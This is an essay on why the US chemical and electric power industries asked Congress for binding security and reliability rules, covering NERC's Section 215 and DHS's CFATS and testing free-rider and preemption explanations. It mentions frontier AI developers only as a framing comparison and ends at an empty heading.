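# Why the US chemical and electric power industries lobbied for binding security rules, and whether frontier AI developers do so for the same reasons

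## The voluntary codes and the laws that followed them

Between 1997 and 2006, the leading bodies of the US chemical and electric power industries asked Congress to impose binding rules on their own companies, meaning legal requirements backed by inspection and penalties. Both industries already had voluntary codes, which are security or reliability rules that an industry body writes and no government can enforce. Congress passed a binding rule for the electric grid in 2005 and one for chemical plants in 2006. Businesses lobby against such rules more often than for them, and the reasons for these two requests are still disputed. Those reasons matter again because frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have also asked governments for regulation.

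### The chemical makers' code

The American Chemistry Council (ACC) is the trade association of the large US chemical makers. In July 2005 its managing director for security told a Senate committee that its 128 members made about 90% of the country's basic industrial chemicals (Durbin, *Chemical Facility Security*, 2005). Members have to follow Responsible Care, a program of ethical principles and management systems that the association began in the late 1980s to improve safety, health and environmental performance. Nash, in a chapter for the National Academies, observed that environmental codes of this type have emerged only in industries that citizens and officials regard as undisciplined, untrustworthy or inherently unsafe, and that the public's low opinion of chemical companies drove the ACC to adopt its own.

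The ACC added security to the program after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It issued guidelines for plants and for transport within about two months, and its board adopted the Responsible Care Security Code in June 2002. The code required each company to rank its sites in four tiers by risk, then assess their vulnerabilities by a rigorous method, such as the one from Sandia National Laboratories, a federal research center. The company then had to make security improvements in proportion to the risk, and have outsiders whom the local community would trust, such as firefighters or police officers, verify the physical improvements. Durbin described the outsiders' task as confirming that the measures were in place, which is narrower than judging whether a plant was secure. The code also covered computer systems and extended to suppliers, shippers and customers.

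By mid-2005 all 2,040 member facilities had completed their assessments, and Durbin put the members' security spending since the attacks at more than $2 billion. Both figures come from an interested party. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, visited ten ACC plants. All ten told the auditors they had made significant progress, so this evidence is also self-reported.

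The code was voluntary only in the sense that companies could stay outside the program. It was compulsory for ACC members and for the Responsible Care Partner companies, a group of carriers, warehouses and logistics firms. Durbin quoted a 2003 GAO count in which ACC members ran about 1,000, or roughly 7%, of the US facilities that handled large quantities of hazardous materials. This share is far below the 90% figure because many places hold dangerous chemicals without making any. *Chemical Facility Security* (Shea and Tatelman 2008), a Congressional Research Service report, mentions propane dealers, universities and water treatment works. An official of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) estimated that about 20% of high-risk facilities had not taken steps comparable to the ACC's, which implies that many non-members had.

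The code had already acquired some legal force in a few places. A 2002 maritime security law put about 240 chemical plants under the Coast Guard, which accepted the ACC's code as an alternative way for plants to meet its requirements. Baltimore did much the same in a local ordinance.

Durbin asked the Senate to pass a law for all high-risk plants, under which DHS would set national standards, inspect plants, and punish violations. DHS could also credit ACC members for what they had done under the code. Durbin preferred a single national program to separate state laws, and he opposed letting security officials second-guess a plant's choice of chemical process.

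### Reliability rules for the grid

The electricity industry's voluntary rules are much older, and they began as a substitute for a law. After a blackout across the Northeast in 1965, Congress considered but did not pass legislation to give the Federal Power Commission, then the regulator, a central role in keeping the grid reliable. The industry took on the job itself and in 1968 founded the National Electric Reliability Council, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). In *Prepared Testimony of David N. Cook*, Cook (2001), NERC's general counsel, told senators that NERC was the industry's response to that legislation. In *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model*, First and Faugust (2025), two lawyers at the agency that now oversees NERC, trace it to recommendations from the Federal Power Commission itself.

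NERC writes the rules for planning and operating the high-voltage grid, not the local wires that run to houses. The companies on a grid need common rules because they share what Cook called a single very large machine. Power flows over all the lines at once, and all the generators turn in step, so if one fails, the others have to work harder. A fault can therefore travel a long way. In 1996 a tree touched a power line in Idaho, and the resulting outage hit San Francisco, Los Angeles and the desert Southwest and shut down a nuclear power plant in California. The usual safeguard is to run the grid so that it could lose its largest line or generator at any moment and stay stable. That sometimes means sending less power down a line than a seller would like.

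Before 2007, nobody in the United States could make a company obey NERC's rules. Cook told the senators that peer pressure was the only means of enforcement, but that companies had generally followed the rules and the voluntary system had worked very well for more than thirty years. However, utilities that used to cooperate had become competitors, and NERC was seeing more violations and more severe ones, so it wanted government-backed rules.

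In this testimony, "security" means the power system's ability to withstand sudden disturbances, such as a short circuit or the unexpected failure of a generator. NERC treated it as one of two parts of reliability, along with "adequacy," which meant having enough electricity to meet demand. The definition of security doesn't mention attackers, although a reader familiar with the chemical industry might expect it to. When NERC first asked for binding rules, it was worried about failing equipment and companies that ran too much power through their lines, whereas the ACC wrote its code with terrorists in mind.

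### Section 215

Congress added Section 215 to the Federal Power Act in August 2005, two years after another blackout cut power to some 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The section borrowed the self-regulatory organization from the securities industry. This is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its industry under government oversight. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which succeeded the Federal Power Commission, provides the oversight, and in July 2006 it chose NERC as the private body.

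The section, in the U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation*, has NERC draft each standard and file it with FERC. FERC may approve a standard that is just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory and in the public interest. It must give due weight to NERC's technical expertise, except on how a standard affects competition. FERC must send back any draft it disapproves, because the section gives it no power to write its own version, but it can order NERC to produce a standard on a particular subject. FERC used these powers freely from the start. *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (FERC, 2008) reports that NERC submitted 107 standards in 2006, and that in March 2007 FERC approved 83 of them and ordered changes to 56 of those 83.

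The 83 standards became enforceable on June 18, 2007. More than 1,400 organizations had to comply, according to NERC's announcement in ElectricNet, *Mandatory Reliability Standards Enforceable For First Time Starting June 18* (2007). They included city-owned and cooperative utilities that had been largely outside FERC's reach. Regional bodies under NERC (eight at first, six now) do most of the auditing. NERC can fine a violator after giving notice and a chance for a hearing. FERC can then confirm, change or cancel the fine, and it can also bring a case without waiting for NERC. The 2005 act allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to FERC's enforcement page, and First and Faugust give the inflation-adjusted maximum for 2025 as $1,584,648. Neither NERC nor FERC can use the section to order a company to build a new line or power plant.

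The same statute also covers protection against attackers. Section 215 defines reliable operation as avoiding cascading failures after a sudden disturbance, "including a cybersecurity incident", which it defines as a malicious act or suspicious event that disrupts, or is an attempt to disrupt, the computers on which the grid depends. NERC had adopted a voluntary cybersecurity standard in 2003. Eight fuller standards replaced it in June 2006, and FERC made them mandatory in January 2008, phased in over three years. They require a company to identify the computer systems that matter most to the grid, run criminal checks on the people with access to them, control electronic and physical entry, report incidents and plan for recovery. A standard on physical attack followed an assault on a California substation in April 2013. It requires owners to identify and protect their critical sites, according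 to *Testimony of Gerry Cauley* (Cauley, 2016), which NERC's chief executive gave to a House subcommittee. The grid's binding rules therefore now also cover "security" in the chemical industry's sense, but that was not NERC's main request when its campaign began.

### Section 550 and CFATS

The chemical law is shorter and gives private bodies a much smaller role. Section 550 of the homeland security appropriations act for 2007, which the president signed on October 4, 2006, required the Department of Homeland Security to issue security rules for high-risk chemical plants within six months. Before the act, the federal government had no authority over security at most such plants, according to the department's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2007), which contains the rules. The rules, known as CFATS, took effect on June 8, 2007.

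DHS wrote and enforced the standards. A plant that held more than a set quantity of any of about 300 listed chemicals had to fill in a screening questionnaire. DHS then decided whether the plant was high-risk and, if so, placed it in one of four tiers, with stricter requirements for the riskier tiers. A high-risk plant had to assess its vulnerabilities, write a site security plan and carry it out. DHS had to approve the assessment and the plan and inspect the result.

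The standards were performance standards, which set a required result but not the method. In Shea and Tatelman's example, a performance standard might require a plant to secure its perimeter, while a prescriptive standard would dictate the height and type of fence. Section 550, as reproduced in the Department of Homeland Security's *Authorizing Statute for the Chemical Facility Anti-terrorism Standards Regulations*, also barred DHS from rejecting a plan because it contained or lacked a particular security measure, though DHS could reject a plan that fell short of the standards. DHS could accept a private body's security program in place of its own requirements if the program met the same standards, so the ACC's code could qualify, but only with DHS's approval.

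A plant that did not meet the requirements first received a written explanation and an order to comply. If it ignored the order, DHS could fine it under a penalty clause that Section 550 incorporates from maritime security law, and could eventually shut it down. Exempt sites included public water systems, wastewater works, nuclear-regulated sites and port plants that the Coast Guard already regulated.

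Unlike Section 215, which has no expiry date, Section 550 was set to end after three years. Congress kept the program going long past that date, then let it expire on July 28, 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 for a two-year extension, but a motion to take up the bill failed in the Senate, as the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) recounts. High-risk plants are now responsible for identifying and reducing their own security risks, according to GAO's *Chemical Security* (September 2026).

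### Competing explanations

Neither industry rejected its voluntary code when it asked for a law. NERC wanted Congress to make rules like its own enforceable against everyone on the grid, and its chief executive still said in 2007, as the first standards took effect, that voluntary guidelines had "worked very well to a point". The ACC wanted a federal law that would cover plants outside the association and give its members credit for their work under the code. It has kept the code throughout CFATS and since, and updated it in 2021, according to its *Responsible Care Security Code* page.

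| Date | Industry | Code or law | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Electricity | Industry founds NERC to lead voluntary reliability efforts | Nobody; peer pressure only |
| June 2002 | Chemicals | ACC adopts the Responsible Care Security Code | ACC, against program members only |
| August 2005 | Electricity | Congress passes Section 215 | NERC and FERC, once standards exist |
| October 2006 | Chemicals | Congress passes Section 550 | DHS, once rules exist |
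| June 8, 2007 | Chemicals | CFATS takes effect | DHS |
| June 18, 2007 | Electricity | First 83 grid standards become enforceable | NERC and FERC |
| January 2008 | Electricity | FERC approves eight cybersecurity standards | NERC and FERC, after a phase-in |
| July 2023 | Chemicals | CFATS expires | Nobody at federal level for most plants |

There are five main explanations for the two requests, and more than one may be true. The industries' own explanation is that a voluntary code cannot bind free riders, the firms that benefit from others' security spending without paying for their own. Companies may also have wanted preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, so that they would not have to satisfy a different rule in every state. A third possible motive is liability cover, meaning any legal protection that comes with a rule, such as a bar on private lawsuits or secrecy for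 security records. A fourth explanation is regulatory capture, in which companies support regulation so that they can shape it to serve themselves instead of the public. Finally, the industries may have seen that binding rules were coming and preferred to ask for a law rather than have one forced on them.

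## The case that binding rules were needed to stop free riders

The ACC and NERC both told Congress that some companies were not doing their share, and neither body could do much about those companies. If stopping this was their real motive, they wanted a law mainly for its effect on companies that ignored the codes, and companies that already followed the codes had little to fear from it.

### What the industries told Congress

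NERC gave the more detailed account. Cook told senators in 2001 that a single utility used to handle reliability for a whole area, and its rates covered the cost. By 2001 those rates had gone or no longer covered the cost, and several competing companies shared the old utility's duties. Following the rules could now cost a company money. When power sales between regions overloaded a line, NERC's procedures required operators to cut back some of those sales. The sellers lost business, and the buyers had to find more expensive power or switch off some of their customers.

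Some companies decided that breaking the rules was cheaper than following them. Cook said that in the summer of 2000 operators had several times left equipment loaded above its known limits for long periods, which put the grid at risk of a major failure. Other companies were "leaning on" the grid, taking power from it improperly and without scheduling it. They were free riding on everyone else's generators, which had to work harder to make up the difference.

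Cook named no companies and didn't say how many violations there were, and NERC stood to gain a lot of authority from the law it wanted. But the blackout of August 2003 supported part of the warning. NERC's president, Michehl Gent, told senators the next year that companies had violated existing standards and that this had "contributed directly to the blackout", according to Electricity Forum's *Electric industry wants grid improvement*. This doesn't prove that the violators were saving money, since a company can also break a rule through incompetence, but the harm reached people far beyond those companies, as the failure spread within seconds from Ohio to New York and parts of Canada. Gent also argued for acting quickly, because "priorities will shift" as people forgot the blackout, and a law would keep companies' attention on reliability.

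The ACC's argument was mostly about its members' security spending and the plants their efforts did not cover. Durbin described the members' $2 billion of spending as voluntary and "at-risk", since a later law might give them no credit for it. Members ran only about 7% of the facilities with large hazardous stocks, and roughly a fifth of high-risk plants had not taken comparable steps. Durbin told the committee that the country would not be safe until every plant that needed protection had matched the members' efforts. The ACC's president, Jack Gerard, made the same case in USA Today, while admitting that industries rarely ask for more oversight. *Chemical manufacturers call for tougher security steps* (2005), an article in the workplace safety magazine ISHN, quotes him as writing, "Our efforts alone are not enough."

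Beth Turner, DuPont's director of global operations security, testified two weeks after Durbin that the company had surveyed more than 500 sites around the world and put about a third of its US sites in its highest-priority group. DuPont paid for new fences, crash gates, cameras, intrusion alarms and more guards at those sites. Contractors at one large plant were running about 2,500 criminal background checks a year. DuPont had finished the work at its priority sites 9 to 12 months before the ACC's deadline, and Turner wanted the law to make sure that "all chemical sites are taking appropriate actions".

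The ACC's two percentages describe different groups of plants. The 7% is a share of all facilities with large hazardous stocks, many of which faced little risk of a terrorist attack, while the 20% is a share of the high-risk plants. About 80% of the high-risk plants had therefore already acted by 2005, many of them without a federal security law requiring it, so the argument for a law depended on the remaining fifth.

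### How one company's weak security affects another's

Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, worked out when companies will pay for protection if their safety also depends on what others do. Their main example is an airline deciding whether to screen its passengers' bags. Screening doesn't make the airline safe, because bags also arrive from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 started in Malta and changed planes at Frankfurt and London, and nobody inspected it at either airport.

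An example with two invented firms illustrates the logic. It uses the same odds as Kunreuther and Heal's example and a tenth of the loss. Each firm would lose 100 in a disaster, and can lose it only once. An unprotected firm has a 0.2 chance of a disaster that starts on its own premises, and protection eliminates that risk. There is also a 0.1 chance that a disaster will spread from an unprotected neighbor, which the firm's own protection can't stop.

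If neither firm invests, each expects to lose 20 from a disaster on its own premises (0.2 × 100) and 8 from its neighbor (0.1 × 100 × 0.8), a total of 28. The 0.8 is the chance that the firm has not already had a disaster of its own. The table gives one firm's expected cost in all four situations, at two prices of protection.

| This firm | Its neighbor | Expected cost if protection costs 19 | Expected cost if protection costs 22 |
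|---|---|---|---|
| Invests | Invests | 19 | 22 |
| Invests | Does not invest | 29 | 32 |
| Does not invest | Invests | 20 | 20 |
| Does not invest | Does not invest | 28 | 28 |

At a price of 19, a firm's best choice depends on its neighbor. If the neighbor invests, the firm also invests, because paying 19 for protection avoids an expected loss of 20. If the neighbor doesn't invest, the firm's expected total cost is 29 if it invests and 28 if it doesn't, so it doesn't. Both firms may therefore invest or both may not, and in either case neither gains by switching alone. Both would be better off if both invested, and a credible pledge to invest from one firm is enough to bring that about.

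If protection costs 22, a pledge to invest in it is worthless, because each firm is better off unprotected whatever its neighbor does. Going unprotected costs a firm an expected 20 instead of 22 if the neighbor invests, and 28 instead of 32 if the neighbor doesn't. So neither invests and each expects to lose 28, although both would have been better off paying 22. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off, and it gives the firms a good reason to ask for a law that binds them both. A fine of just over 4 for going unprotected would be enough to make investing cheaper whatever the neighbor did.

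With these odds, a firm will protect itself whether or not its neighbor does if protection costs less than 18. If the cost is between 18 and 20, a pledge can work. Between 20 and 28, the firms need something stronger, and above 28 they are better off without protection. The three boundaries are *p*(1 − *q*)*L*, *pL* and *pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL*, where *p* is the chance of a disaster at the firm itself, *q* is the chance that one spreads and *L* is the loss.

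Kunreuther and Heal considered remedies other than government rules. If each firm had to pay for the damage it caused to other firms, going unprotected would cost it about 30 and it would invest. But someone would have to prove where the disaster began, and the Lockerbie investigators needed months of forensic work to trace one bag. A trade association could also require its members to take precautions and to refuse business with anyone who didn't, as when airlines turn away bags from carriers that failed to screen them. The association sometimes doesn't need to recruit every firm. *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) sets out the conditions under which a small coalition can tip the others into investing. Tipping relies on firms that want to invest once enough others have, so it would not move a firm that prefers to stay unprotected when everyone else is safe.

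### What the companies shared

The grid fits this model well. A utility that follows every rule can still lose power because of a tree in another state, as happened in California in 1996. The grid resembles the version of the model that Kunreuther and Heal built for computer networks, where one infected machine can infect all the others. A bomb on a plane can explode only once, so adding airlines hardly changes each airline's incentive to screen bags, but each unprotected member of a network adds to the risk for every other member. With ten firms and the same odds as before, a firm would protect itself regardless of what the others did only if protection cost less than about 7.7, compared with 18 for two firms. The threshold falls toward zero as the network grows.

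NERC also could not shut out rule-breakers, as associations usually do, because the grid, as Cook put it, has no valves or switches. FERC could not step in either, since about a third of the country's transmission facilities lay outside its jurisdiction and it had no clear authority over reliability on the rest.

The model can also explain why the voluntary system lasted for thirty years and then began to fail. While customers' rates covered the cost of reliability, following the rules cost a utility little, and peer pressure was enough to make it comply. Competition made compliance more expensive. The grid had always been interdependent, but now a company could gain more by leaving others to pay for reliability. This is the best evidence for the free-rider explanation in either industry, because it accounts for both NERC's request and its timing.

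The free-rider argument fits chemical plants less well, because an attack on one plant doesn't usually spread to another a hundred miles away. Plants on neighboring sites do share some danger, and a thief could steal a chemical from a careless customer. But good security at one plant may even make others less safe. Kunreuther and Heal discussed a burglar who sees an alarm on one house and picks a different one. If terrorists choose their targets the same way, an unprotected plant doesn't get a free ride from its neighbors' security. The two economists noted that their main model leaves out this effect on other plants because it treats the chance of an attack as fixed.

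Free riding can explain why the ACC's members asked for binding rules only if they were losing something because of what non-members did. Governments have other good reasons to regulate, but these don't explain why the companies themselves asked for it. A law covering every high-risk plant would make sense if attackers moved on to easier targets. It would also make sense as protection for people who live near the plants, who would suffer much of the harm from a toxic release and have no say in how much a company spends on guards.

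*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how much chemical companies' reputations had suffered from one another's failures. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, a decade that included the disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India. Industry polls found that people did not distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) makes the general point that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. Non-members could also share in what the ACC achieved, since, as Nash observed, a company can benefit from a trade association's lobbying without joining it and accepting its code.

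On this view, a successful attack on a careless manufacturer would have damaged DuPont too, so DuPont had a reason to want that manufacturer regulated. The argument is plausible for chemical makers but much weaker for the propane dealers and water treatment works among the other 93% of facilities, because few people would have blamed DuPont for an attack on a waterworks.

The members could also lose sales to rivals that spent less on security. Durbin quoted Richard Falkenrath, a witness at an earlier hearing, who had said that ACC companies deserved "a level playing field". However, the sums were fairly small. The $2 billion averaged about $1 million for each of the 2,040 facilities over nearly four years. Durbin put the whole industry's annual sales at $460 billion, so the members' security spending came to little more than 0.1% of industry sales a year. It was a somewhat larger share of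 the members' own sales, since they made up only part of the industry, and a maker of cheap bulk chemicals might have felt the expense more than others. Even so, few customers would have changed suppliers over a difference of that size.

The two industries therefore made the same argument about different kinds of loss. A power company could save money by breaking the rules and black out its neighbors as a result. A careless chemical company mostly endangered itself and the people nearby, though it also did some damage to the reputation of the ACC's members and perhaps lost them a little business.

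### Whether Responsible Care worked without penalties

The free-rider argument also assumes that a voluntary code alone can't stop free riders. Researchers have tested this assumption on Responsible Care more thoroughly than on almost any other industry code, although they measured pollution and accidents rather than security.

When King and Lenox studied the program, it had almost no means of enforcement. Companies assessed their own progress and sent the results to the Chemical Manufacturers Association, as the ACC was then called. The association could expel a company for persistently ignoring the code, but had never done so. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a collective agreement.

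King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical facilities, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each facility's reported releases of 246 toxic chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They compared the total with what they would expect from a facility of that size in that line of business. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to belong to the program. From 1990, when the program began, members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was statistically significant in the simpler analysis, but not when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, and they warned against concluding that the program had done harm. They were more confident that it had not made members improve faster.

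Over the same decade the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Only non-members cut their emissions faster after 1990. King and Lenox suggested that some companies had joined for the reputation and then done little to earn it, because outsiders could not tell them apart from other members.

Critics later found weaknesses in the method. Companies choose whether to join, and those that join may differ from the others in ways that also affect their pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias by looking for influences on membership that were unrelated to the plant being studied. A working version of the paper gives the example of Dow Chemical. If political pressure in New Jersey pushes Dow to clean up a plant there, Dow may find it easier to join the program, which would also make its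 Louisiana plant a member's plant. But the pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to cut pollution in Louisiana, so any change there is more likely to come from the program.

The published result, from 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, was worse for the program than King and Lenox's. Members' plants released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable non-member plants, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year.

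The same two economists got a very different result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. A second method, which matched members' plants with similar ones outside the program, gave a reduction less than a quarter as large. Their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, define these accidents as ones that killed at least one person or put three in hospital.

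A likely reason for the difference is that a company pays for much of the damage when its plant blows up, whereas other people breathe most of its pollution. If so, companies' record on security should be more like their record on accidents than their record on pollution. A Washington Post editorial that Durbin cited said the ACC's members had "both financial and practical interests in not having their chemical plants blown up". The accident results therefore give some support to the ACC's claim that its members were taking security seriously.

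The pollution results fit the association's account less well. Durbin placed the problem among companies outside the ACC that had never adopted the code, but King and Lenox found free riders among the ACC's own members, who benefited from the program's reputation without doing the work. This strengthens the case for binding rules, but it also means the ACC's members needed them as much as other companies did.

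The association responded that it had changed the program. When the Duke Chronicle, a student newspaper, covered the pollution research in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the ACC's representative pointed to the new security code and its outside verification. From 2005 the ACC also required members to get outside certification for the whole program. Certification doesn't seem to have made much difference. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no detectable effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities and found no detectable effect on accidents.

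The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care® Metrics Illustrate Meaningful Industry Progress* (2024) gives more flattering figures: companies in the program are four times safer than US manufacturing as a whole and three times safer than the chemical industry as a whole. These simple averages can't separate the program's effect from differences between the companies that join and those that don't.

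King and Lenox contrasted Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's code, which was backed by the threat of government action. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a private body, inspects its members' reactors. Twice it passed its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition, which may also help explain why its code did better. King still argues, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programs discipline their members with pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have outsiders check compliance. NERC asked Congress for an arrangement much like the nuclear one, with an industry body writing the rules and a federal agency backing it.

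### Whether a level playing field burdens smaller rivals

When a large company that has already paid for its fences calls for a "level playing field", it may want a law because smaller competitors will find the same fences harder to afford. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Proponents of the free-rider argument can't simply dismiss this explanation, because both motives lead large companies to ask for the same law.

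The two-firm example shows why they are hard to tell apart. Suppose protection costs 15 for firm A and 27 for firm B, perhaps because B is smaller or has an older plant. A invests whatever B does, because protection saves it at least 18. B never invests voluntarily. Without a law, A's expected cost is 25 (15 for protection and 10 for the danger B still poses), and B's is 20. If a law makes both invest, A's cost falls to 15 and B's rises to 27. A gains 10 and B loses 7, so the law is worthwhile overall, but B will still oppose it. If protection costs B 35 instead, B loses 15 and the law does more harm than good. A still gains 10, so it supports the law in both cases. The two firms in this example don't compete, so A is not trying to hurt B.

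DuPont looks a lot like firm A. One of its sites kept following the Coast Guard's security rules after it stopped receiving the cargoes that had made it subject to them. Turner explained that the site had already made the investment and thought the rules improved its security. A new law would cost such a company very little, especially if the government gave credit for past work, as both Durbin and Turner asked. Turner wanted credit on grounds of "efficiency and fairness", and Durbin said that members were "not asking for anything less stringent than everybody else". Both may have been sincere, but other companies would still have paid most of the cost of the law.

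Some details suggest that the companies were not lobbying to burden their rivals. Durbin asked for requirements in proportion to risk, which would have spared a small plant with little to attack, while a uniform rule would have burdened rivals more. Many facilities outside the ACC did not compete with its members. And if security added an average of only about 0.1% to large companies' costs, requiring it would have done little harm to most competitors. The burden on small plants may have been heavier, though, because a guard or a gate costs about the same however much the plant sells.

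On the grid, binding rules were more of a risk to new competitors than to small ones. Reliability rules limit how much power a seller can move, so whoever sets the limits can affect which sales go ahead. Cook recognized this danger and told the senators that the rules had to be "fairly developed and fairly applied". The coalition behind NERC's bill included state consumer advocates and city-owned utilities as well as the big private ones, which makes a plot against new competitors less likely. As a precaution, Congress still told FERC not to defer to NERC on how a standard affects competition.

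## The case that industry wanted one federal rule in place of many state laws

By the end of 2005, before Congress had acted on chemical security, Maryland, New York, New Jersey and Baltimore all had rules of their own, and a company with plants across the country could expect more to follow. Such a company may prefer a single federal rule, even a demanding one, because it would answer to one regulator and argue over the wording only once, in Washington, instead of in every state capital.

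### Defensive preemption

DeShazo and Freeman (2007), in *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation*, call this motive "defensive preemption". They took the idea from Elliott, Ackerman and Millian, who argued in 1985 that the car and soft coal industries were partly responsible for the first significant federal air pollution laws. Both industries faced inconsistent and increasingly strict state laws, so they asked Congress for uniform standards that would override them. The car makers got much of what they wanted. Currie (1970), in *Motor Vehicle Air Pollution*, complained that the Air Quality Act of 1967 severely restricted the states' power to deal with exhaust fumes.

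A law of this kind sets a federal ceiling, which stops states from requiring more than the federal government does. A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states go further. If the 1985 argument is right, an industry will start asking for a federal law once states have begun to legislate, or look likely to, and it will ask for a ceiling.

DeShazo and Freeman added that state laws also lead supporters of regulation to turn to Congress, because they want help with a problem that no state can solve alone. When industry and these supporters both ask for a federal law, it should come sooner. Its form depends on factors such as what the strongest interest groups want and which policy tools suit the companies it covers. Writing about climate change, DeShazo and Freeman expected that federal legislation would soon include a cap-and-trade scheme, which limits total emissions and lets companies trade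 permits. The House passed one in 2009, but the Senate did not. State laws may give an industry a reason to ask for a federal law without being enough to produce one.

*A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization* (Johnston, 2014) explains federal environmental law differently. In Johnston's account, older industrial states were already cleaning up their air, and they gained an advantage by using federal law to impose minimum standards on less developed states that competed with them for industry. Companies and workers in the older states supported the law for that reason. If chemical companies had reasoned this way, those in New Jersey would have wanted Congress to bring other states up to New Jersey's level, but a federal minimum would have been enough, and they would not have needed Congress to stop New Jersey from going further.

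### What Maryland, New York, New Jersey and Baltimore required

Three of the four sets of rules, including Baltimore's ordinance, drew directly on the ACC's security code. Durbin told the Senate in July 2005 that Maryland's law mirrored the code and that New Jersey had recognized the code as a "best practice".

New York's law was lenient for a different reason. Its sponsor, state senator Michael Balboni, described its history at a June 2006 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *H.R. 5695, Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Act of 2006* (2007). His first bill, in 2003, included penalties and "went nowhere". The chemical industry told him that state-by-state regulation would be a problem and asked for a bill without penalties. The version Governor George Pataki signed in July 2004 had none. It required the state's homeland security office to survey plants and suggest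 improvements, and Balboni called the result "a voluntary compliance measure". The office identified 144 high-risk sites among more than 2,500 places that stored chemicals. By the hearing, its staff had visited all 22 sites in the top tier, where a release could endanger more than 50,000 people.

New Jersey went further. In 2003, its security task force approved a set of best practices built on the codes of the ACC and the American Petroleum Institute, and many plants began to follow them voluntarily. On November 21, 2005, Acting Governor Richard Codey made them compulsory for 140 facilities, which had 120 days to assess their vulnerabilities. David Moore, a consultant who advised companies on chemical safety, told the House committee that New Jersey was the first state to require plants to protect themselves against terrorists. He also pointed out that the order made companies prove they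 were following practices the industry itself had developed.

The order contained one requirement that the industry disliked much more. At 43 of the 140 sites, the owner had to study inherently safer technology, which means reducing the hazard itself instead of guarding it, for example by storing less of a toxic chemical or replacing it with a milder one. The owner had to report whether such changes were feasible but didn't have to make them. The only similar rule Moore knew of was an ordinance in Contra Costa County, California, which dealt with accidents and had applied to eight refineries and chemical plants since 1999.

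### What the ACC asked for

By 2005 the ACC had supported the Maryland and New York statutes and was helping both states carry them out. But Durbin told the Senate that year that state legislatures were "beginning to fill the vacuum", and that the country needed a national program, "not a patchwork of potentially conflicting state efforts".

By June 2006 the request was more specific. Durbin asked the House Committee on Homeland Security to override any state requirement that was not "substantively the same as" the federal one. The wording came from the federal law on transporting hazardous materials, where it makes sense because a truck may cross several states in a day and the driver can't repack the load at every border. For chemical plants, it would have left states very little room to set their own rules. New Jersey could have kept requiring a study of safer processes only if the federal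 government required one too. New York's law might also have been overridden, because it differed from the federal bill in many ways.

The change between the two hearings fits the theory, since New Jersey issued its order in the meantime, but it is weak evidence. By June 2006 there was also a House bill with a clause on state law, so Durbin had a text to amend. And the ACC was already asking for a federal law in July 2005, when the only state laws it faced were the two it had supported.

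The patchwork of state laws may not have been a heavy burden on chemical companies. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Who Should Have Air Supremacy?* makes the usual case for uniform rules with the example of cars, which are sold nationwide. If two states disagree, a car maker may have to build two versions of a model. A chemical plant stays in one state and has to follow only that state's security rules. A company with plants in ten states would still have to pay for extra legal advice and paperwork, but it could run each plant differently. The existing rules also had a lot in common, and a company that followed the ACC's code had already done much of what they required.

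The ACC therefore had more reason to worry about strict state rules than about inconsistent ones. Inherently safer technology is the clearest example. New Jersey had just given itself a role in the decisions about chemical processes that Durbin wanted to leave to companies. The study was a modest burden, but another state might copy it, or New Jersey might later require companies to make the changes they had studied. At the 2006 hearing, Durbin repeated that the ACC had supported the New York and Maryland laws, but mentioned only a good working relationship with New Jersey.

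The National Petrochemical & Refiners Association, whose members included nearly all US refiners, also wanted any federal chemical security law to override state and local ones. It told the committee that companies had received conflicting instructions from different authorities after the recent Gulf Coast hurricanes. Yet it said in the same statement that it did "not advocate legislation" on chemical security, so the prospect of more state rules had not persuaded it to ask for a federal law. Its members may have felt less need for one because the Coast Guard already regulated most of their plants. Even so, the ACC must have had some further reason for wanting a law, since both associations disliked the state rules but only the ACC asked Congress to act.

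### What Congress enacted

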